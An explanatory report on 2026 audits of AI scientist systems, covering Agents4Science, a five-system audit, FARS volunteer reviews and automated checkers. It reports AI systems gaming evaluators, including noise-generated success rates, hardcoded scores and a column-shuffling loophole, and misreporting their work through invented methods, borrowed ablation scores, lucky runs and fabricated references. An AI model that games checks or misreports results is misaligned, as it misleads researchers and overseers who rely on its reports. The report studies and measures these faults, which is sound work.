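At least three groups have studied the conference's public records, but two of them didn't examine the code. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026) is a blogger's analysis of the reviews. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 247 of the submissions with papers by people, looking for weaknesses such as repeated passages and claims made without build-up.

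*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, checked the code of all 27 accepted papers that had code available, and of a sample of 27 rejected papers that also had code. The other 21 of the 48 accepted papers had no available code, so they could not be checked. Hui Chen, the first author, also led the work on MLR-Bench.

Claude Code, this time running a newer model, listed each numerical result and figure in a paper as a separate claim. It then looked for conflicts between the paper and the code, and ran the code when reading it wasn't enough. Chen and colleagues count a claim as fabricated if the data, the procedure or the result differs from what the paper describes. That definition includes honest mistakes, so "fabricated" is a stronger word than the test justifies.

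| | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers checked | 27 | 27 |
| Papers with at least one fabricated claim | 16 (59.3%) | 22 (81.5%) |
| Claims checked | 2,438 | 1,387 |
| Claims confirmed | 19.8% | 30.0% |
| Claims that could not be settled | 68.5% | 16.5% |
| Fabricated claims | 11.7% | 53.6% |

In total, 38 of the 54 papers (70.4%) had at least one such claim. This rate gives accepted papers too much weight, because they make up half of the sample but only 19% of the complete submissions. If rejected papers included code as often as accepted ones, the rate for all submissions with code would be about 77%.

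The accepted papers look much better than the rejected ones, but the auditor could confirm or refute less than a third of the accepted papers' claims. Some of the others may also be wrong, so the true gap could be smaller than it looks. However, a single bad claim counted against a paper, and the accepted papers had more chances to have one, with about 90 claims each compared with 51 for the rejected papers.

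Most of the 1,027 fabricated claims (883) involved an experiment that differed from the paper's description. Another 117 involved a wrong result and 27 the wrong data. Submission 220 reported a success rate of 85.5% and defined success as reaching a goal within a limited number of steps, but its evaluation script generated the rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without counting any successes. Submission 307 claimed an improvement on real datasets, but its scores were hardcoded near a comment about "creating synthetic data". Much like the catalyst paper, both submissions reported results from placeholder code that should have been replaced before the write-up.

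One such line can invalidate a whole table, so the 883 claims come from far fewer than 883 separate mistakes. Chen and colleagues don't report how many papers had each kind of fault, so the share of papers whose method section describes something the code didn't do is unknown. The 70.4% doesn't measure that share, though the large number of procedural faults suggests that it is high.

Human experts checked 144 of the claims that Claude Code had flagged as fabricated and agreed on all but two. These claims came from 30 papers, including ten from the conference. The experts did not look for faults that Claude Code had missed. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 claims, so passing their review was little evidence that a paper's code was sound.

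### Who submitted, and what they sent

Authors chose what to submit. Trehan and Chopra, whose accepted paper passed a code audit, submitted the only one of their four ideas that had worked. Miyai and colleagues submitted a paper to get feedback from the AI reviewers. Authors who pick their best result should submit fewer faulty papers, but an experimental conference may also attract work that authors would not submit elsewhere.

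Human involvement could also raise or lower the rate. A careful co-author might notice that a success rate varies only by a little noise. But a person can also break a program while tidying it up, or upload a demonstration version instead of the one that produced the results. The auditor guessed that something like this had happened with submission 213. Careless uploads and experiments that never took place both count as fabrication in the 70.4%.

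## How often does a paper describe a different method from its code?

In an audit published in May 2026, Meng and colleagues found that the method section did not match the code in 36 of 75 papers (48%). The papers came from five AI scientist systems, including the team's own, ScientistOne. One system's result is unreliable, and leaving that system out gives 26 of 60 (43%). Chen and colleagues didn't report how many Agents4Science papers described a procedure that the code never carried out.

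### Seventy-five papers that nobody selected

The tasks came from ADRS, a collection of research problems in computer systems. Each task asks for a program that solves a practical problem, and supplies starter code and an evaluator, which is a fixed program that runs the solution and scores it. There were five tasks:

- Prism: place several language models on a set of graphics cards.
- Cloudcast: send data across cloud networks as cheaply as possible.
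- EPLB: balance the work among the parts of a large language model that run on different cards.
- LLM-SQL: rearrange a table so that a language model reading it can reuse more of its earlier computation.
- TXN: order a batch of database transactions so that the whole batch finishes sooner.

The auditors compared ScientistOne with AI-Scientist-v2, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. All five systems used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to write both the code and the papers. Each system did every task three times, producing 15 papers. The auditors restarted runs that crashed for outside reasons, such as a limit on requests to the model, but never repeated a run to get a better score.

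Every run produced a program and a paper, and nobody picked out the best papers, so this sample is better for estimating a rate than most of the earlier ones. The tasks are narrow, though. Each paper is about one program and its score from one evaluator, while an ordinary machine-learning paper may compare several methods on several datasets.

### How the checks work

One of the audit's four checks looks for invented references. The other three involve code.

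Score verification compares the score in the paper with the score of the submitted program. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, finds the main score in the paper. The auditors then run the program through the official evaluator five times, because some evaluators give a slightly different score each time. The paper passes if its score is close enough to the average of the five. The permitted gap, as a share of that average, is

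max(1%, 3*σ* / |*s̄*|)

where *s̄* is the average and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the five scores vary. Suppose they average 200. If all five are identical, the paper can report anything from 198 to 202. If the standard deviation is 2, the permitted gap grows to 3%, so anything from 194 to 206 will pass. Meng and colleagues left out the EPLB papers because the score on that task depends partly on the speed of the hardware. That leaves 12 papers per system, or 60 in total.

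The second check looks for programs that break the rules of the task, for example by storing the answers to known test cases or exploiting a loophole in the evaluator. Such programs can still pass score verification. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads each program, along with the evaluator and the rules, five separate times, and the program counts as a violation if the model flags it at least three times.

For the method check, Gemini 3.1 Pro judges several times whether the paper's method section faithfully describes the code, and the majority verdict is final. Simplifications such as leaving out implementation details are acceptable. According to Meng and colleagues, only a "fundamentally different algorithm" counts as a mismatch.

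### The results by system

| System | Scores that reproduced | Programs that broke the rules | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Total | 42 of 60 | 11 of 75 | 39 of 75 |

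The method described in the paper differed from the code in 36 of 75 papers. Ten of these mismatches came from AI-Scientist-v2, and excluding that system leaves 26 of 60. ScientistOne could arguably be excluded too, because its developers designed it to pass checks like these. Excluding both systems leaves 25 of 45 (56%).

All three percentages are averages over the systems the auditors chose. The mismatch rate was 80% for AutoResearchClaw and 7% for ScientistOne, so swapping one system for another could change the average a lot. The rates for single systems are also imprecise. With 15 papers, AutoResearchClaw's true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The two-paper gap between ScientistOne and AI-Researcher could easily be due to chance.

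Meng and colleagues distrust AI-Scientist-v2's results on rules and methods because its code files contained tuning loops and record-keeping alongside the solution, and the judges counted this extra code against it. An appendix gives a more serious reason. AI-Scientist-v2 uses a language model to choose its best program, then writes the paper about that program. The auditors added a step that picked the highest-scoring program instead, which was a different algorithm in all 15 runs. They didn't regenerate the papers, so they may have caused many of the ten mismatches themselves. The judges passed the other five papers, so either one description happened to fit both algorithms or the judges missed the difference.

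DeepScientist's row shows that a correct score is little evidence of an accurate method section. Ten of its papers described a method that didn't match the code. At most three of those were about EPLB, so at least seven were among the 12 papers whose scores the auditors checked. Only one of those 12 failed the check, so at least six papers reported a score that reproduced but described a method that the code did not use.

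### A score from a different experiment

One AI-Scientist-v2 paper on Prism reported a score of 25.39, but the program the system selected scored 22.79. Higher is better on this task, and the human experts' solution scores 21.89, so the reported score was 16% above the experts' score, while the program's actual score was 4% above it.

The auditors found the 25.39 score in the system's records, under an ablation labelled "Ablate KVPR-Aware Initialization". Judging by the label, the system had altered or removed the way the program chooses its starting arrangement. The altered version did better, so a careful researcher would probably have concluded that the original component hurt performance. The writing model instead reported the altered version's score as the selected program's result.

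Three more AI-Scientist-v2 papers contain a score borrowed in this way. Meng and colleagues write that the writing model picks the most favourable number, but in one of the four cases it picked a number 4.7% worse than the real one. Confusion between experiments may explain these cases just as well as a preference for high scores.

It isn't entirely clear how the program that scored 22.79 was selected. The auditors write in one place that the final program comes from the first two stages of the search, and in another that they picked the highest scorer from all four. If they picked from all four, they should have chosen the version that scored 25.39, unless a second run failed to reproduce that score.

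### Failures that came from the re-run

Scores failed to reproduce in 18 of 60 papers (30%), but some of these papers probably reported a score their program had achieved.

Two of AI-Scientist-v2's seven failures are of this kind. The programs tuned their settings in a loop that ran only if a certain environment variable was not set. The variable was unset during the research but set during the re-run, so the programs used their default settings in the re-run. One of them scored 22.34 instead of the 26.26 in the paper. The variable's name, which contains "ADRS" and "EVAL_GUARD", suggests that it belonged to the auditors' evaluation code.

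AutoResearchClaw also had seven failures. It splits its programs across several files, but the ADRS tasks expect a single file, and five of its 15 programs crashed in the re-run because their helper files were missing. Anyone who received only the submitted file would see the same crashes, so these results can fairly be called irreproducible, though the crashes don't show that the reported scores were false. AutoResearchClaw's copy of the Cloudcast evaluator also included a patch that the official one lacked, which changed the scores.

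In other failures, the paper plainly misreported the result. An AutoResearchClaw paper on LLM-SQL, where scores run from 0 to 1, reported 1,538,006.69 because the system had computed a different quantity and presented it as the benchmark score. A DeepScientist paper on Cloudcast, where the aim is to cut costs, relabelled the cost as a benefit, which made its worst result look like its best. Another AutoResearchClaw paper failed the check because of a fairly honest report, which gave a score of 0.0 and explained that the program had not worked with the evaluator.

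Meng and colleagues classified 22 errors, including those in the EPLB papers. In 13 of them, the paper and the program used the same measure but gave different values. Nine of these gaps were within 5%, small enough to be random variation, but Meng and colleagues report that these nine consistently favoured the paper. If random variation were equally likely to raise or lower a score, all nine would favour the paper only about once in 500 times. The systems had more likely reported a lucky run, a form of post-hoc selection.

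### What the papers described instead

Meng and colleagues also sorted the mismatches between method and code into three classes, excluding AI-Scientist-v2. A paper with several findings can appear in more than one class, so the entries in the last column add up to more than its total.

| Kind of mismatch | Findings | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| A component in the paper is missing from the code, incomplete or replaced by something trivial | 49 | 19 |
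| The code uses a different class of algorithm | 37 | 15 |
| The code contains hidden elements that seem meant to mislead an evaluation | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 25 |

The appendix's total of 25 papers is one short of the 26 in the main results because the auditors could not classify one DeepScientist paper on Cloudcast. The three remaining competitors also have 25 mismatches, but these are a slightly different set of papers, which includes the unclassified paper and excludes a ScientistOne paper counted in the appendix.

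The table also suggests that the judges were stricter than their instructions. They found a different class of algorithm in the code of only 15 of the 25 papers, so they failed at least ten for missing or misleading parts alone. Some of these gaps are serious. An AI-Researcher paper on Cloudcast described a method that spread data over varied routes, but the code assigned the same route to every part of the data. Others are fairly small. A DeepScientist paper described a 2-gigabyte memory safeguard, but the code had only a basic overflow check. Counting only the 15 papers with a different class of algorithm would lower the rate from 43% to about 25% of the 60 papers.

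In the clearest cases, the paper described a much more elaborate method than the program used. An AutoResearchClaw paper on TXN described a method called STAR that tracked conflicts between transactions in a compact binary code, estimated the cost of each ordering with a quick approximation, and spaced the most troublesome transactions evenly. The program instead tracked conflicts with ordinary Python sets, ran the full simulator at every step, and grouped certain transactions together rather than spacing others out. The paper's score of 3,311 was 3% above the re-run average of 3,214, so the program worked about as well as the paper reported.

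All nine findings in the third class came from AutoResearchClaw. The auditors called them "deceptive", which may be too strong for some. In two papers, the program chose its solver based on the value of a variable called CONDITION or ABLATION. Programmers often use such switches to run several versions of an experiment from one file. The papers should still have mentioned the switches, because each presented a single algorithm. In three other papers, the code does seem to have been written to raise the score without solving the problem.

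In most of these mismatches, the error is in the paper's description, not in the code's computation. The programs were often good. On Prism, the best programs from the five systems scored within 0.01 of each other. But any explanation a mismatched paper gave for its program's success would describe a different algorithm from the one that was run.

### The "LLM-guided" solver

ScientistOne's only paper that did not match its code was about Cloudcast. It described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used "LLM-guided evolutionary search", meaning that a language model would guide the program as it gradually improved its routes. The submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

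ScientistOne has a Claim Verifier that is supposed to catch these mismatches. Meng and colleagues write that it cross-checks the method against the code, but according to their appendix, it checks claims about the method only by looking for overlapping wording in the paper and the experiment log. ScientistOne uses a language model to search for good programs, so the log may well have mentioned such a search. The writing model could then have confused how the system found the program with how the program works. A DeepScientist paper made a similar claim, describing an "LLM-driven evolutionary search over 27 generations" when the code was a standalone load balancer.

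The audit describes this case inconsistently. The main text attributes the "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" to ScientistOne, while the appendix attributes a solver with the same name, also for Cloudcast, to AI-Researcher. Both systems used the same model on the same task, so both may have produced the phrase. But *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), a summary for a wider audience, uses it as an example of competing systems' errors and doesn't mention that ScientistOne's paper had the same fault.

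### A writing stage that cannot see the program

AutoResearchClaw had the lowest match rate, which Meng and colleagues blame on its pipeline's structure. The system writes code in stages 10 to 13 and the paper in stages 16 to 23, where the writing model has no access to the program's logic. That would explain invented methods like STAR.

The system's safeguards fit this explanation. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), its developers' own account, describes a mechanism that lets only grounded numbers and verified citations into the final paper, but does not mention a similar check on descriptions of the method. In the audit, only three of the system's 196 references were invented, and all three were the same wrongly titled entry from a list that comes with the software. SAGE, which uses the same writing stages, has the same weakness. Ma and colleagues found that its method sections sometimes even named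 statistical tests that the code had not used.

But the appendix also offers a competing explanation, that missing helper files were the dominant cause of AutoResearchClaw's failures on both scores and methods. If a component was in one of those files, a judge who saw only the main file could have reported it as missing when it existed. However, only five programs lacked files, while 12 papers had mismatches, so at least seven papers need another explanation, and the writing stage is the obvious candidate.

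Nobody has rerun AutoResearchClaw with its writing model given the code to test whether this reduces mismatches. Access alone might not be enough, since DeepScientist uses a single agent for both coding and writing, yet ten of its 15 papers had mismatches. The agent was also instructed to look up references with the search tools provided, but it didn't use them in any of the 15 runs, and 42 of its 201 references were invented. It may also have written method sections without opening its own code.

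### How reliable are the verdicts?

The 43% is a language model's count. People checked only a sample of the model's method verdicts and did not correct the counts. Meng and colleagues don't report how large the sample was or how often people agreed with the model. For scores, rules and references, people checked every failure before publication and removed the false alarms.

Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the papers and judged them. This doesn't obviously favour any one system, since all five used it, but a model may be less likely to notice a misleading description that it would have written itself. Even without that problem, the best models in *SciCoQA* found only 46.7% of real mismatches between papers and code. Meng and colleagues did not estimate how many faults they missed, but they think the true failure rate is probably higher than the one they report.

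The result of the rules check can depend heavily on the judges' vote. On LLM-SQL, the evaluator counts rows and characters but doesn't check the columns, so a program can raise its score by moving values between columns, which ruins the table. Three systems each submitted a program with this exploit. The judges flagged AI-Researcher's by a majority, DeepScientist's in two of five readings and ScientistOne's in one of five, so only AI-Researcher's counted as a violation. ScientistOne therefore has a perfect record on rules, even though its own developers say one of its programs contains the exploit.

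Google's team disclosed this in a footnote, along with much else that weakens its case. It also gave AutoResearchClaw nearly seven times its default number of attempts to improve a solution. But the comparison still favored ScientistOne, which discards programs that break the rules before it writes a paper, then checks the draft for many of the faults the audit covers. The competing systems were not prepared for the audit in this way, and none of them was designed for these tasks.

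Poor adaptation probably doesn't explain most of the method mismatches. AI-Researcher needed changes to 19 source files, the most of any competitor, but had the fewest mismatches. AutoResearchClaw needed two small patches and had 12 mismatches, while DeepScientist needed no patches and had 10.

*Beyond the Text* (2026) uses a stronger design, in which people judge every paper. They manually audit 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published methods, and Claude Code only suggests possible problems. Missing material is a serious obstacle, however, because ten of the repositories had no source code available and 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model.

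### When the auditor can answer "can't tell"

Meng and colleagues' judges had to decide whether a method matched its code or not. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, allowed a third answer, that the records were insufficient to decide. Their group, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared its own system, XCIENTIST, with three others on three research tasks. Adding up the tasks gives these results for claims about which method the system had implemented:

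| System | Claims | Confirmed mismatches | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 43 | 2 | 29 |
| EvoScientist | 33 | 0 | 24 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 38 | 0 | 33 |
| XCIENTIST | 122 | 1 | 7 |

The auditors confirmed mismatches in only three of 236 claims. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 43% because it is a share of claims, and one false claim is enough to make a paper's method section wrong. The auditors also couldn't settle three quarters of the competitors' claims. Wang and colleagues report a "claim drift rate" that adds these unsettled claims to the confirmed mismatches. For InternAgent-1.5, it reached 100% on two tasks where the auditors confirmed no mismatches in the implementation.

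Meng and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra search for more evidence on all 198 unsettled records, including those about literature and conclusions. It found support for 135 (68%) and mismatches in 35 (18%), and left 28 open. People also reviewed 20 selected records and changed six labels, all to "supported". One of the six had been a confirmed mismatch. Reviewing all the method verdicts by hand might have removed some of the 26 mismatches too.

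### Rewriting the paper to fit the code

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, from an overlapping Google team, that checks its method sections before publication. The team ran the same four checks on papers the system had written about problems from a leading machine-learning conference. The system used newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. At first, the method matched the code in 39 of 50 papers. The team then discarded one paper whose program broke the rules, leaving 38 matches in 49 papers.

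Next, the team had a coding agent list the discrepancies between each paper and its code, and a writing agent correct the method section. All 49 papers then passed. This is the best evidence so far that access to the code helps, provided the system has to use it. Before the correction, 22% of the papers had a mismatch, which suggests that better models alone had not removed the problem.

The perfect result may overstate how well the papers match their code, because the repair step looks for the same discrepancies as the final check, and a mismatch that both miss would count as a pass. The repair also changes only the text. If a coding agent has replaced the planned method with something simpler, as in the implementation drift that Trehan and Chopra described, the corrected paper will describe the simpler method accurately, but the original idea will remain untested.

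## What did reviewers with access to the code find in the FARS papers?

In the spring of 2026, 55 volunteers reviewed 140 papers by FARS (Fully Automated Research System), with access to each paper's code, logs and raw outputs. At least one reviewer put an integrity flag on 39 of the papers (27.9%). People made these judgements, whereas a language model judged the methods in Google's audit of 75 papers. But the flags cover much more than unfaithful code, and two reviewers of the same paper rarely agreed about them.

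### A run that kept every finished paper

According to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026), Analemma started its system, FARS, on 12 February 2026. It ran for 417 hours and finished 166 papers, all on AI and machine learning. The run cost about $186,000, or roughly $1,120 per paper. Analemma supplied nine starting topics, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, but let the system explore others, and 94 of the papers fell outside those topics.

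The developers published all 166 papers, including weak ones and negative results, so this set represents the system's ordinary output much better than Sakana's three workshop papers did. It still leaves out projects that failed before the writing stage. The papers' identifiers run to at least FA0328, so if FARS numbers its projects in order, about half of them never became papers.

FARS also stored its plans, code, logs and drafts in a public archive as it worked, so an outsider can trace a number in a paper to the run that produced it. This is impossible for systems that release only the final program.

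### The safeguards, and a fault they would miss

The developers built several measures into FARS to keep each paper faithful to its experiments. When an experiment finishes, FARS immediately saves the output in a version-control system, which records every change. Before any writing starts, one agent reviews the proposal, plan, results and related literature and decides what the paper can claim. It draws up a blueprint that links each central claim to the experiments and files that support it.

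A second agent then writes the paper from the blueprint. Scripts generate the plots from the saved outputs. The system checks the draft's references, figures and tables, compares its numbers with the source files, and looks for unsupported or overstated claims.

This is a big improvement on AutoResearchClaw, whose writing model has to guess how the program works. But the developers don't list comparing the method section with the code among their checks on the draft, and checking the numbers against the files can't reveal a wrong computation.

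The FARS paper "Cap-and-Spill" may have this problem. It is about mixture-of-experts models, which divide their work among many smaller networks called experts. The model sends each token (a word or part of a word) to the right experts, which are often on other graphics cards. The baseline reserves room for 43 tokens per expert, the worst case, and most of that room usually stays empty. Cap-and-Spill reserves room for 16 and sends any overflow in a second pass. The paper reported that this was faster.

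In the blog post *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?*, Mao (2026) couldn't see where the speed-up came from, because the second pass would need room for the other 27 tokens. Mao used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to examine the code. According to its analysis, the second pass also had room for only 16 tokens, so the program would silently drop tokens whenever an expert was assigned more than 32. The analysis attributed the whole speed-up to defects in the baseline, which copied data unnecessarily and stopped to synchronise the processor and the graphics card 17 times, compared with four for the new method.

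If that is right, the timings may be genuine, but they compare a method that can lose data with a badly written baseline. But Mao doesn't describe running the code, and gave Claude a list of criticisms to start from, which may have influenced its answer. It is unclear whether this paper was among the 39 that the volunteers flagged.

### How the volunteers worked

The developers advertised for reviewers on social media and received 583 applications. They chose 88 people, mainly for their research area, academic standing and experience. Most were PhD students, and 72 of the 88 had already reviewed more than 20 papers. Between 21 March and 12 April, 55 of them submitted at least one review.

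Reviewers chose which papers to review, with a limit of three reviewers per paper. The developers received 284 reviews and threw out two. One was a copy of a review of another paper, and the other discussed a paper that FARS hadn't written. That left 45 papers with one review, 48 with two, 47 with three and 26 with none.

The review form was based on the ICLR conference's but added an integrity audit. Conference reviewers normally assume that authors are honest about what they did, but the FARS reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code repository, experiment logs and raw data, looking for eight kinds of fault. They were supposed to flag only deception and claims that the artifacts contradicted. A narrow experiment or a garbled author name in a reference to a real paper counted as a weakness, not an integrity problem.

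It isn't clear how thoroughly the reviewers checked the code. Each wrote about five reviews on average, and the developers don't report how long a review took or how many reviewers ran any code. Reviewers disclosed using a language model in 210 of the 282 reviews, which the developers say was mostly for polishing and summarising.

Analemma's team, which developed FARS, ran this audit. It recruited the outside reviewers, wrote the standard and analysed the results. Two names appear in both the byline of the team's article and the list of reviewers, although these could be different people with the same names. The developers describe the audit as a structured expert analysis, not as independent peer review. The reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient, however. Their average rating was 3.17 out of 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance, and nobody gave more than 6. The developers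 released all but six of the reviews, so others can check their counts.

### Flags and ratings

The reviewers recorded integrity flags in 47 of the 282 reviews (16.7%). Most of the flags came with low ratings:

| Overall rating | Reviews | Reviews with a flag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 10 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 27 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 88 | 9 | 10.2% |
| 6 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |

The developers conclude that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. That may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it, because the same person gave both the rating and the flag. A reviewer who finds that a table of results matches nothing in the logs will give the paper a low rating, while a reviewer who never opened the logs might give it a 6. So the 2% doesn't show that highly rated papers are nearly free of faults. A fairer test would compare one reviewer's flags with other reviewers'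 ratings of the same papers.

### What the reviewers objected to

The developers used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the reviewers' written comments into the eight categories of fault. One review could fall into several categories. The developers don't mention any human check of the model's labels.

| Kind of fault | Examples | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews with a flag |
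|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design | Leaked test data, unfair comparisons, hand-picked random seeds | 64 | 22 |
| Internal inconsistency | Different numbers for the same quantity | 37 | 19 |
| Language and reasoning | Vague generalisations, stock phrases | 31 | 4 |
| Invented or misdescribed methods and baselines | The paper describes one model and the code runs another | 22 | 20 |
| Invented or unverifiable results | Numbers that contradict the logs or appear in no file | 21 | 16 |
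| Invented references | Papers that don't exist | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical and logical errors | Circular reasoning | 7 | 3 |
| False novelty | Known results presented as new | 5 | 1 |

Altogether, 124 reviews (44.0%) mentioned at least one of these faults, while 47 contained a flag. Much of the difference comes from complaints about experimental design, which reviewers often treated as ordinary weaknesses.

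The entries in the last column add up to 98 because the 47 flagged reviews appear in about two rows each on average. A review that flagged an invented reference and also complained about leaked data would appear in both rows. The 22 in the first row therefore doesn't mean that 22 reviewers considered the experimental design a breach of integrity. The pattern is much clearer for misdescribed methods, where 20 of the 22 reviews that mentioned one had a flag, compared with one in six reviews overall.

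That row includes method-code mismatches, but also methods and baselines that don't exist in the literature. Since a paper could have up to three reviews, the 22 reviews cover between 8 and 22 papers, or 6% to 16% of the 140. Even the higher figure is well below the 43% in Google's automated audit. FARS may describe its methods more accurately, perhaps because its writing stage can draw on the whole project. Alternatively, volunteers may have overlooked mismatches that a model reading every program would have noticed, or the model may have been too strict.

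The results row also combines different problems: invented numbers, numbers that disagree with the logs, and cases where FARS reported results from a better-scoring configuration than the one it described. The 21 reviews cover between seven and 21 papers. FARS was supposed to compare every number with its source, so unless the reviewers were mistaken, some errors got through. Scores taken from another run may also be counted under internal inconsistency, because mixing runs can give a paper two values for the same quantity.

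None of the eight categories is specifically for bugs, though some bugs fit one of them. If the program attaches the wrong penalty to each crop disease, a reviewer could reasonably call that a misdescribed method, since the code doesn't do what the paper describes. Leaked test data counts as poor design. But if the paper uses the same wrong formula for a score throughout, the error has no obvious place on the form, and a reviewer working through the list might never look for it.

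### A paper with one flag and two good reviews

The three reviewers of FA0064 rated it 6, 6 and 4, and one of them flagged it. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), members of the FARS team, later posted it as a preprint titled *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*.

The paper is about reducing the computation language models need to process long texts. These models have many layers. In a layer with full attention, every token can draw on all earlier tokens, which takes much more computation as the text grows. With sliding-window attention, it can draw mainly on recent ones, in this case the last 2,048. A model can save computation by using full attention in only some of its layers, and the question is which ones.

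FARS tested each of a model's 36 layers by using full attention in that layer alone while the model read the prompt, then measuring how much better the model predicted a known answer. It kept full attention in the nine layers with the largest gains. The resulting model correctly answered 64.6% of 500 questions about long conversations. The score was 54.2% with full attention in nine evenly spaced layers and 65.0% with 18.

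Readers can see two weaknesses without opening the code. First, FARS took the 54.2% and 65.0% baselines from an earlier paper by other researchers instead of running them itself, so differences in setup could account for some of the ten-point advantage. Tang and colleagues disclose this.

The second weakness is in a control experiment. A layer might score high because it needs distant information, which is what the method is meant to detect, or because the model is sensitive to any change in that layer. To tell these apart, FARS repeated the measurement on prompts of about 1,500 tokens. The layers ranked differently, which FARS took as support for the first explanation. But those prompts fit inside the window, where full and sliding-window attention are equivalent. The scores should all have been zero apart from rounding errors, so the second ranking was probably little more than noise and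 would have differed from the first whichever explanation was right.

The developers mention only "artifact-level integrity concerns" in their summary, which suggests a problem in the code or the records. The reviewer may therefore have flagged something other than these two weaknesses.

Before posting the paper, the team did a short integrity check and didn't change the experiments or results. According to the paper's disclosure, the references are real and the results "originate from actual code execution". If so, FARS didn't invent the numbers, but the code could still differ from the method in the paper. The disclosure doesn't address that possibility.

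### Why 27.9% may be too high for bad code

The 27.9% is too broad to be a rate of unfaithful code, because a paper with sound code and one invented reference also counts as flagged. Of the 47 flagged reviews, at most 36 mentioned a misdescribed method or an unverifiable result, so at least 11 were about something else, such as references or contradictory numbers. More than 11 probably were, because some reviews mentioned both a misdescribed method and an unverifiable result, and the 36 counts those twice.

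*Beyond the Text* found inconsistencies between claims and code in 28 of 96 repositories (29%) from AutoSOTA. This percentage is close to the previous one only by coincidence, because it covers a narrower set of faults.

The 26 papers without a review add some uncertainty as well. The share for all 166 papers would be 23% if none of the 26 deserved a flag and 39% if all of them did. Reviewers chose papers that interested them, so the 26 may differ from the rest.

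### Why it may be too low

A paper with one reviewer has only one chance to be flagged. Suppose a paper has a fault that deserves a flag, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding it. If two reviewers work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the chance of at least one flag rises from 40% to 64%. With a third reviewer, it is 78%. In general, if each reviewer finds the fault with probability *d*, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers does so is

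1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

The 40% is invented, but the overlap between the flags gives some idea of the real figure. The 47 flags fell on 39 papers, so only eight went to a paper that already had one. That number would have been about five if the flags had been spread among the reviews at random, and about 24 if reviewers of the same paper had always agreed, so agreement was hardly better than chance.

One explanation is that reviewers missed most of the faults. If every flag was justified and every fault was equally easy for every reviewer to find, the overlap implies that a single reviewer found about 27% of the faults and that about 61% of the papers deserved a flag. The 61% estimate is extremely rough, since it would be 100% with five repeats instead of eight, and 33% with 14.

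The other explanation is that reviewers had different standards for flagging a paper, or sometimes flagged one by mistake. In that case the true share could be below 27.9%. Checking each flag against the code, and then looking for the same fault in the other reviewers' written comments, might show which explanation is better.

Checks applied more uniformly across papers have often found more problems. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed, GPT-6 Astra judged every paper four times and only 21 of 135 passed, although it also applied a stricter standard. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose coding agents the same research topics and collected 39 papers from each. They had two people examine every paper and compared the reported results with the files. The results didn't match in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's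 Codex, 31% by Claude Code and 77% by Kimi Code.

The closest FARS category, invented or unverifiable results, applies to at most 15% of the reviewed papers. That would put FARS between Codex and Claude Code, which is plausible for a system that checks its numbers before publishing, but a less careful search would also produce a low figure. Zhang and colleagues also scored 102 FARS papers, but they used only the manuscripts, so they can't tell whether their own inspection would have found more than the volunteers did.

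## Can a reviewer or an automated checker catch these faults?

Nobody knew how many faults the FARS papers contained, so the volunteers' audit can't show how many they missed. Measuring that requires projects with known faults, and Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah put together a set of them. An automated checker given only the paper did little better than chance. When it was also given the logs and code, it was right about three quarters of the time.

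### With and without the logs and code

The 2025 preprint of *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults the researchers had looked for in their audit. For each fault, they collected 200 projects by Agent Laboratory and AI-Scientist-v2, half with the fault and half without, and labelled them by hand. The model received rules for spotting one fault and had to answer yes or no.

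Since half the projects were faulty, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The checker was right 51.4% of the time from the paper alone and 74.0% with the logs and code. In this table, a false alarm is a clean project that the checker flagged:

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
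| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The two systems had rarely or never leaked test data or misused measures on their own, so the researchers planted those faults. To plant a leak, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no evidence of the leak, and a checker with only the text could do no better than chance. That is realistic for a silent error, but the poor result would then be partly due to the study's design.

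Planted leaks may be easier to find in code than natural ones. Post-hoc selection occurred naturally, and the checker missed a third of those cases even when it had every log.

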